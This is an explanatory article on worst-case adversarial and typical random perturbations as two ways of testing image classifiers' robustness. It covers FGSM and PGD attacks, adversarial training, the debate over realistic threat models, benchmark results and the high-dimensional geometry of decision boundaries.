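# Worst-case and typical input perturbations: two ways to test the robustness of neural networks

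## What is the difference between a worst-case and a typical perturbation?

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that should not affect the answer. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the camera sensor has added some grain, or after somebody has altered the pixels slightly to fool the software. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. In one kind of test, they search for the allowed change that does the most harm, called a worst-case or adversarial perturbation. They can also fix a probability distribution over changes, draw typical perturbations from it without regard to the model, and count the errors. The same network can pass one test almost perfectly and fail the other almost completely. Most of the evidence on both comes from image classifiers, so the definitions below use images.

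### Classifiers, images and distances

A neural network is a function made of many simple layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier is a network that takes an image x and returns one score for each of C possible labels. The label with the highest score is the prediction, h(x). The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss measures how bad the output is, given the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the softmax value for y. It is close to zero when that value is close to one, and it grows without limit as the value approaches zero. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

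An image is a list of d numbers. A grey image with n pixels on each side has d = n², and a colour image has three values per pixel, so d = 3n². CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes often used in this research, has n = 32 and d = 3,072. Each image is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a perturbation δ moves it to the point x + δ. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with a single label, and regions with different labels meet at decision boundaries. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two labels as the set of points where their scores are equal. The prediction switches there only if the two tied scores are also the highest. A perturbation that changes the prediction moves the image across a decision boundary.

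The two standard measures of a perturbation's size are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the d values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that changes one value by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone has size 0.5 in both norms. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level scale, has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

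The choice of norm therefore decides which changes count as small. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, limits changes to CIFAR-10 images to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. These limits are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters the true label. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 is faint but exceeds the ℓ2 limit, while changing a single value by 0.5 meets the ℓ2 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

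### The two tests

Let Δ be the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. Write 1{...} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E for the average over labelled inputs (x, y). Then

worst-case accuracy = E [ minimum over δ in Δ of 1{h(x + δ) = y} ].

The minimum drops to 0 as soon as a single allowed perturbation produces an error, so an input counts as correct only if the classifier is right about it everywhere in Δ. For the other test, put an average over a distribution ω in place of the minimum:

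random-perturbation accuracy = E [ average over δ drawn from ω of 1{h(x + δ) = y} ].

The inner average for one input is the classifier's probabilistic robustness at that input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives both definitions in essentially this form, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies them to medical images. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret the probability as a long-run frequency, the share of perturbations that would leave the prediction correct if one kept drawing them indefinitely. Both tests can also use the loss instead of a count of errors, as in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021). The worst-case test then takes the maximum loss over Δ, and the random test takes the mean loss over ω.

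In these formulas, the minimum is inside the average over inputs, so each image gets its own worst perturbation. Wang and colleagues prove that accuracy would be the same or higher if a single perturbation had to serve for every image. Accuracy is always measured against the correct label, y, whereas Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares the perturbed prediction with the original prediction. A network that labels a certain cat "dog" under every perturbation is perfectly robust at that image by Zhao's definition but has a robustness of zero by the formula above.

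*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of worst-case perturbation, the one that raises the loss most within a fixed radius and the smallest one that changes the prediction. If the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for a correctly classified image is larger than the radius, no perturbation within the radius causes an error. Zhao also considers whether any error exists within the radius. Unlike the random test, all three worst-case questions can be defined without a probability distribution.

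A test that uses random numbers can still be a worst-case test rather than a probabilistic one. Many attacks start from a random point but search for the worst perturbation. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image, is also a worst-case method, because its purpose is to certify a radius within which no error exists. Zhao uses it as the example of mistaking a randomised method for a probabilistic one.

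A perturbation is typical if it is drawn without reference to the network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also require random perturbations to be independent of the input, which seems too strict. Wang and colleagues point out that camera noise may be heavier in the dark parts of an image and that motion blur depends on the object's speed, so a realistic ω can vary with x.

### Why worst-case accuracy cannot be the higher of the two

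If ω only produces perturbations in Δ, the worst-case score is at most the random score, both for each input and on average over inputs. An input that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in Δ scores 1 on both tests. If some perturbation in Δ causes an error, the input scores 0 on the worst-case test, and its score on the random test cannot be lower than 0.

The condition on ω matters. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has no maximum size, so a large enough draw could turn any picture into any other. Rice and colleagues note that this makes the worst case over such noise meaningless. A network may well also have high worst-case accuracy within a tiny Δ and low accuracy under heavy random noise from outside Δ. That does not contradict the inequality, because the two accuracies are measured on different changes.

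The inequality gives the direction of the gap but not its size. Wang and colleagues measured the gap on a ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. For the random test, they drew uniform noise within the ℓ∞ limit. For the worst-case test, they ran ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into Δ whenever it leaves. The percentages are shares of the images that the network classified correctly before any perturbation.

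| Largest change per value | Accuracy under uniform noise | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 0.05% |

At 8/255, the network is nearly perfect under typical perturbations and nearly useless under attack, even though the images and the set of allowed changes are the same. The attack column may still overstate worst-case accuracy, because an attack can only count the failures it finds, and computing the exact worst-case accuracy is intractable for networks of practical size. Croce and colleagues therefore treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A stronger attack may lower that bound.

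If ω puts all its probability on the most harmful perturbation for each image, the random test becomes the worst-case test and the two accuracies are equal. If the failing perturbations are isolated points that a continuous distribution hits with probability zero, random-perturbation accuracy is 100% even though errors exist. Rice and colleagues criticise the worst-case test because it gives full weight to regions too small ever to matter by chance, and the random test because it can give almost no weight to regions that are small but not negligible.

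### Three failures in a thousand

Suppose an input has 1,000 allowed transformations, all equally likely, and exactly three of them cause an error. The input fails the worst-case test, but the network gives the right answer on a randomly drawn transformation with probability 99.7%. The input would also fail the worst-case test if 900 of the transformations caused errors. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) makes the same point with two inputs, one surrounded by points that are 99% correct and the other by points that are 1% correct. The worst-case test counts both inputs as non-robust, though an error is much easier to find near the second.

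A system in use does not meet only one perturbation, however. Let p be the probability that one draw causes an error, here 0.003. One draw passes with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k of them pass with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For k = 10 this gives 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%, and for k = 1,000 it gives about 95%. The chance passes one half at the 231st draw. It is still below 100% at 1,000 draws because independent draws repeat some transformations and skip others. Testing every transformation on the list once would be certain to find all three failures.

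The same calculation describes worst-of-k testing, which lies between the two extremes. The tester draws k random perturbations of an input and keeps the most harmful one. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to rotated and shifted images. With k = 1, it is the random test. As k grows, the result approaches that of the worst-case test, provided that p is above zero, but it does so slowly when failures are rare. If p is one in a million, a thousand draws find an error only about 0.1% of the time. An input that survives a thousand random draws may therefore still have a failure that an attacker could find directly.

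The formula applies to a single input with its own p, not to the average p over a test set. Two classifiers can both have a random-perturbation accuracy of 99.7% but very different worst-case accuracies. For classifier A, every input fails under 0.3% of the transformations. For classifier B, 0.3% of the inputs fail under all the transformations and the rest fail under none. Worst-case accuracy is then 0% for A and 99.7% for B, and worst-of-1,000 accuracy is about 5% for A and 99.7% for B. Which classifier is preferable depends on whether the same input will come back many times in slightly different forms.

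### Pixel noise and structured transformations

Whether a perturbation is structured or unstructured is a separate question from whether it is worst-case or typical, though the two are often confused. An unstructured perturbation may alter each pixel value without regard to its neighbours. A structured one changes many values together according to a rule, such as a rotation, a shift, a change of brightness or a smooth stretching of the picture. The terms describe which changes are allowed. An adversarial pixel pattern is still unstructured, even though the attacker has fitted it to the network, because the set it comes from does not constrain how neighbouring pixels vary together.

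All four combinations exist.

| | Unstructured pixel changes | Structured transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | The pattern within 8/255 per value that raises the loss most | The rotation, among those up to 30°, that harms the classifier most |
| Typical | Gaussian noise added independently to each value | A smooth deformation drawn at random |

What counts as a "small" change depends on the column. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a person, but almost every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is therefore 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Engstrom and colleagues point out more generally that a small rotation or shift can be a large change in these norms. Structured tests therefore need their own limits, in degrees or in pixels of displacement, and worst-case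 accuracy within an ℓ∞ limit doesn't guarantee accuracy on rotations that fall outside it.

Typical perturbations can be unstructured, like Gaussian noise, or structured, like elastic stretching. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes both among its 15 image corruptions and scores both by average accuracy, with no attacker involved.

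An adversarial pixel pattern and a random rotation differ both in how the perturbation is chosen and in the family it comes from, so a difference in accuracy between them could be due to either. The ResNet18 figures avoid this problem because both columns concern pixel changes within the same limits. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021) uses only typical perturbations and varies the family. It compares a network's response to random smooth deformations with its response to random pixel noise of the same ℓ2 size.

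## Why has research concentrated on small worst-case perturbations?

Worst-case testing of neural networks began as a study of how networks generalise, not of security. Researchers assumed that a network that classifies an image correctly would also classify nearly identical images correctly, because a tiny change does not normally alter what an image shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for tiny changes that caused misclassification and found one for every image they tried.

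Their method fixed a wrong label l and searched for the shortest perturbation that produced it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to h(x + δ) = l, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so the researchers instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l. They adjusted the weighting until they found a small perturbation that made the network output l. On AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, 64 such perturbations changed the pixel values by a root-mean-square average of 0.0065, less than two steps on the 256-level scale. The paper named the altered images adversarial examples.

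Szegedy and colleagues set random perturbations aside from the start. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, and they speculated that such pockets lie close to virtually every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. By contrast, when they added heavy Gaussian noise to MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, a network still got about half the digits right, even though a person could hardly read them. They also thought the random deformations already common in training were inefficient, because their distribution stays the same throughout, whatever the network's current weaknesses.

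Adversarial examples built for one network often fooled another, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run. In one experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images and scaled up the perturbations made for the first network to a root-mean-square size of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of images perturbed this way, compared with 2.7% of images with Gaussian noise of the same size.

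### From a single gradient step to the min-max objective

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Take a linear score w·x, where w is a list of d weights. A perturbation changes the score by w·δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

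w·δ = ε(|w₁| + ... + |w_d|) = εmd,

where m is the average absolute weight. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels the image has, but its effect grows with d. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 96m, although no single value has moved by more than 0.03.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. They replaced w with the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each pixel value raises the loss:

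δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient calculation per image. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it drove one network's error rate to 89.4%. It was also cheap enough to run throughout training, so they trained a network on a loss that gave equal weight to the original and the perturbed images. The error rate on FGSM perturbations fell to 17.9%. This was an early form of adversarial training.

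A single step is a crude search, however. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on FGSM perturbations at larger ε had learned to handle those particular perturbations and showed no resistance to attacks that took several steps. They proposed a single objective for both attack and defence:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

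The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. The idea of minimising the worst outcome goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Mądry and colleagues showed that it was workable for neural networks, using PGD for the inner maximisation. PGD is the attack used on the ResNet18 in the previous section, and for an ℓ∞ limit of ε it runs as follows.

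1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Keep the network's weights fixed and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has gone more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values within the valid pixel range. This is the projection.
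5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check the prediction.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) ).

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 256-level scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so it may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive three times in a row, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection brings back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, it goes down to 106. FGSM cannot make that correction, since it computes the gradient only once.

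To train a network, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each image and then took an ordinary training step on the result. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss still fell steadily. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, their network had 87.3% accuracy on unperturbed images. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

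The spread of those figures shows how much the result depends on the search. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image were nearly the same. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but conceded that isolated, more harmful points could exist. Many proposed defences were less carefully tested. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues counted 18 that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported.

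### Why the worst-case test took hold

Security is the reason papers give most often. An attacker chooses the inputs, so the share of perturbations that cause errors matters little if one gradient calculation can find one that does. The attacker also doesn't need the network's weights, because perturbations computed on one network often cause errors in another. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 64.2% of images correctly when the attack used gradients from a separately trained copy. That is higher than the 45.8% it reached when the attack used its own gradients, but far below its accuracy on unperturbed images.

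A second attraction of worst-case testing is that it can provide a guarantee covering sensor faults, odd lighting and deliberate attacks, as long as the change stays in Δ, without anyone estimating how often each occurs. If the maximum loss over Δ is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct label has a softmax value above one half everywhere in Δ, so the network always predicts it. Random-perturbation accuracy depends on the distribution ω, and a tester who picks the wrong ω may learn little about the system in use. However, PGD alone doesn't provide the guarantee, because it may miss the maximum. Worst-case accuracy also still depends on which test images the tester collected, because it is an average over them.

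Small worst-case perturbations are also easier to optimise than most other changes to an image. The gradient gives a useful direction for changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, and projecting the result back within the ℓ∞ limit only requires clipping each value.

Results from different laboratories are comparable when everybody uses the same norm and radius. RobustBench fixes both and scores networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning and includes two automated variants of PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, follows an existing benchmark's protocol at 8/255, so it can compare its method with competing ones without rerunning them. It reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 0.46 points above the best published result for a fast method. A difference that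 small would be meaningless if the two results came from different protocols.

Finally, worst-case perturbations can expose what a network relies on, which is a reason to study them even if no attacker will ever use one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, give an example with two classes of images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. Every pixel in the first class is also brighter by an invisible amount a, and every pixel in the second is darker by a. A linear classifier can reach 100% test accuracy by using only the brightness and ignoring the stripes. Independent pixel noise would seldom reveal this, because the bright and dark changes nearly cancel over the whole image. A worst-case search reveals it immediately, because darkening every pixel of a vertical-stripe image by slightly more than a changes the prediction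 but leaves the stripe intact. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that deep networks use similar proxies, because very small perturbations are enough to fool them.

### Small changes and unchanged labels

Researchers assume that a small perturbation leaves an image's correct label unchanged, so they don't check the perturbed images one by one. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as having a "heuristic labeler" that copies the label of the nearest original image. This assumption makes automatic testing possible, since a PGD run over 10,000 images needs no human judges.

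For very small perturbations, the assumption is easy to defend. An 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no reason to respond to them. The usual limit of 8/255 is eight times that size, so that argument does not cover it. The case for 8/255 depends instead on what people can see in ordinary photographs.

If the radius is too large, a perturbation can remove the information needed to identify the label. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing each value by at most 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues raised this point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier could achieve that on balanced classes against a worst-case attack, so the attack used must have been too weak.

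A radius can also be too small to include harmless changes, such as the one-pixel shift of the striped image in the previous section. Enlarging the radius to cover such shifts would include images that look completely different, so no single radius separates the changes that preserve a label from those that do not. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures all at the same ℓ2 distance from one original, some nearly identical to it and others badly degraded.

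Even a network that passes the test may have decision boundaries where people would not put them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of the human choices, while the majority view of other participants predicted them with at least 85% accuracy. The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because whichever label a person picks, exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches it. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed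 with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Labelling images correctly within a small radius of photographs therefore does not ensure that a classifier will agree with people about images further away.

### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

The main objection to this research came from within the field. Gilmer and colleagues, a group at Google Brain and Princeton that included Ian Goodfellow, examined the security claims in papers on defences against small perturbations. Well over fifty of these papers used what the group called the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it only within a small norm limit. The group looked for a real system whose attackers would have to obey such rules, but found no compelling example.

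The attackers in their examples have constraints, but none has to keep the perturbation's norm small. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can try to evade automatic detection by cropping the video or adding a thick border, because viewers will put up with either. A spammer designs an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who writes malware can change its code almost without limit, as long as it still works. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which is easier than printing a subtle pattern and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

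An attacker may not need to alter an image. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations increase the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried less restricted attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. An attack that altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit legible, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the network's weights or gradients, and typically found an error within six tries. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that tests on random transformations, including kinds held back from training, would measure progress more reliably than further attempts to compute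 the worst case within a norm limit.

Goodfellow disagreed with part of this, and the paper prints his dissent. In his view, the number of errors in the input space matters less to an attacker than whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks. FGSM perturbations occupy zero volume, yet they fool most undefended networks. He also proposed weighing the two kinds of accuracy by how often attacks occur. If a fraction q of inputs comes from an attacker, expected accuracy is

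(1 − q) × accuracy without attack + q × accuracy under attack.

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy by c points and raises accuracy under attack by g points is worth having when q, the fraction of inputs that are attacked, exceeds c/(c + g). For one defence that the paper discusses, this threshold was 7.1%.

Another reply is that small perturbations were never meant as a realistic threat. Gilmer and colleagues report that the 2014 paper used them as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 that hope had largely failed, because the best defences optimised the metric directly and did not work against other kinds of attack. A stronger, logical argument is that an attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a network that fails the small-perturbation test will certainly fail the broader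 one. Passing the small-perturbation test proves much less, since the network may still fail on larger changes.

The objection is therefore much stronger against requiring perturbations to be small than against assuming the worst case. Later work still assumes an attacker but no longer uses a norm to limit the size of the perturbation. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, goes from pixel perturbations to jailbreaks, in which a user writes prompts to make a language model produce objectionable content. The user can write anything, since there is no original prompt to stay close to.

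### The best worst-case results so far

Image classifiers have improved a good deal under the standard rules. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the results of all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with those of ordinary classifiers. The table gives the network with the highest AutoAttack score in each category, and the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier on unperturbed images.

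| Images | Limit | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The newest networks in the compilation date from 2024, and the four in the table all use MeanSparse, a technique that modifies a network after adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 score is too high. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers the network's accuracy to 42.25%, just below the 42.66% of a 2023 network without MeanSparse. The other three scores may be inflated too. The ImageNet score can be compared with that of a network without MeanSparse, for which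 Reznik and colleagues confirmed 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.7% on unperturbed images, though on a sample of only 1,000 images.

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ score is about 29 points above the 2017 score of 45.8%, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than twenty steps of PGD. The network still gets 6.4% of images wrong without any perturbation and another 18.3% wrong only under attack. On ImageNet, the attack accounts for 16.7 points of error and ordinary error for more, 21.2 points, so the test set attack would succeed there about once in every five tries.

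Goodfellow's formula gives the share of attacks above which a robust network is more accurate overall than an ordinary one. The following figures assume that the ordinary network gets nothing right under attack, which is close to the truth at these limits. The robust CIFAR-10 network is the better choice over the best ordinary one if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks within the ℓ∞ limit. The threshold is about 16% for ImageNet and, using the 2023 network, 33% for CIFAR-100. Part of the robust networks' loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 limit to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100.

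## How much larger must random noise be than an adversarial perturbation?

If the decision boundary is flat, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to cross it, where d is the number of input values and both lengths are ℓ2 norms. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for the 224 × 224 colour images that many ImageNet classifiers take (d = 150,528). Trained networks have curved boundaries, so the estimate may be less accurate for them.

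### A random direction in many dimensions

Take a classifier with two labels and a flat boundary, and let r be the distance from an image to that boundary. The shortest route runs along the boundary's normal, the unit vector u at right angles to it. A step of length t along some other unit vector v brings the image closer by only t(u·v). If steps may go forwards or backwards along v, the image reaches the boundary at

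t = r / |u·v|.

The squares of the d components of a random unit vector v add up to one, so by symmetry each square has a mean of 1/d. This is true for any choice of perpendicular axes. If one axis lies along u, then u·v is the component of v on that axis, so its typical size is 1/√d, which makes t about r√d.

The distance to the boundary varies a good deal between random directions. In high dimensions, √d(u·v) is approximately standard normal, so its absolute value has a median of about 0.67. A step of about 1.5r√d, or 82r for CIFAR-10, therefore reaches the boundary in half of all random directions. The mean distance is infinite because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

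Noise of length r√d, spread over d values, has a root-mean-square change of r per value. If a perturbation of total length 0.25 fools the classifier, random noise has to change a typical pixel value by about 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, to fool it.

The two tests differ by a similar factor under an ℓ∞ limit. The sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues changes a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Uniform noise between −ε and ε changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3. If d = 3,072 and the weights look like Gaussian draws, the attack moves the score 77 times as far as one standard deviation of the noise. This gap makes it less surprising that the ResNet18 in the first section handled uniform noise almost perfectly but mostly failed under PGD within the same limit.

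### The worst case inside a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied perturbations that are partly random and partly adversarial. They draw m random directions and let the attacker use any combination of them, which restricts the perturbation to a random m-dimensional subspace. With m = 1, the attacker can only choose how far to go along one random line, and with m = d, the input dimension, the attack is unrestricted.

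The attacker's best choice is to follow the projection of u onto the subspace, the part of the normal that lies within it. The squared length of that projection is a sum of m squared components with a mean of 1/d each, so it is about m/d. The shortest perturbation in the subspace that reaches the boundary therefore has length

r√(d/m).

By the theorem, if there is one flat boundary and m is at least 250, the square of the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.3 times d/m with probability at least 90%. The range is much wider for m = 1, as expected from the spread of single random directions.

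Because the factor depends on a square root, access to even a small fraction of the dimensions helps the attacker a great deal. If m = 0.01d, the perturbation has to be only 10 times as long as an unrestricted one. On a 224 × 224 image, the attacker would then have 1,505 of the 150,528 dimensions to work with, and the perturbation might still be invisible.

Worst-of-k testing tries random directions one at a time, which is far less effective than combining them. Among 1,000 random directions, the best one typically has a component of about 3.4/√d along the normal to the boundary. The best combination of all 1,000 has a component of about 32/√d, so it crosses the boundary with a perturbation roughly a ninth as long.

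Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) law on four trained networks, using 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image. The table gives the average ratio of the shortest perturbation they found in the subspace to the shortest they found without restriction.

| Share of dimensions, m/d | Predicted ratio | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
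| 1/4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The averages are within 10% of the prediction for every m tested, and the errors grow slightly as m shrinks. The smallest m tested is d/100, so the measurements do not test the √d law for a single random direction. For that case the paper shows one example, a picture of a cauliflower. VGG-F classified it as an artichoke only when the added noise was clearly visible.

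### How flat does the boundary have to be?

For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the law still holds approximately if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. If R is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, the curvature is κ = 1/R, which is zero for a flat boundary. The condition is

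κr ≤ 0.2 m/d,

apart from a factor that is close to 1 for large m. The ratio then stays between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), again apart from factors close to 1.

A rough calculation explains the m/d in this condition. A perturbation of length r√(d/m) moves the image mostly parallel to the boundary. Over a distance s in that direction, a boundary with curvature κ bends by about κs²/2. Substituting s = r√(d/m) gives a bend of κr²d/(2m), which is small compared with r only if κr is well below 2m/d. For m = 0.01d, the theorem requires R to be at least 500 times r. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, it requires more than 15,000 times r, and the omitted factor makes the requirement far stricter.

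The curvature condition applies to the boundary between each pair of labels, so it allows sharp corners where three labels meet. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature κ in the full input space, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary looked nearly straight except near such corners. Curvature estimates from one set of slices satisfied the condition down to about m = d/1,000, so the theorem still does not cover single random directions (m = 1).

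A decade later, Paiton and colleagues directly measured the curvature of decision boundaries in CIFAR-10 networks. They found that the boundaries curved less in random subspaces than in subspaces built from adversarial directions. This supports the √(d/m) law, which concerns random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundaries even flatter.

The adversarial subspaces that Paiton and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with a flat boundary. They searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly, and on the ordinarily trained network people would not notice any of the first 50 perturbations. One flat boundary cannot produce this result, because the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and every direction at right angles to that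 perturbation runs parallel to the boundary. Even nine flat boundaries, one for each of the other CIFAR-10 labels, would allow only nine directions. The boundary must therefore bend around the image in directions that an attacker would choose, even if it is nearly flat in random ones. The finding also counts against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, partly explains the flatness. It proves that a network with random weights and a fixed number of layers is very likely to be almost linear around any given input x, and that a step along the gradient of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of its output. The proof does not cover trained networks. It also needs a limit on depth, because a random network with enough layers computes a nearly constant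 function, which has no adversarial examples.

### From an error rate in noise to a nearby error

The same geometry works in reverse, so an error rate under random noise gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image. The part of this noise that points along the normal of a flat boundary is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the boundary must lie at

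r = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

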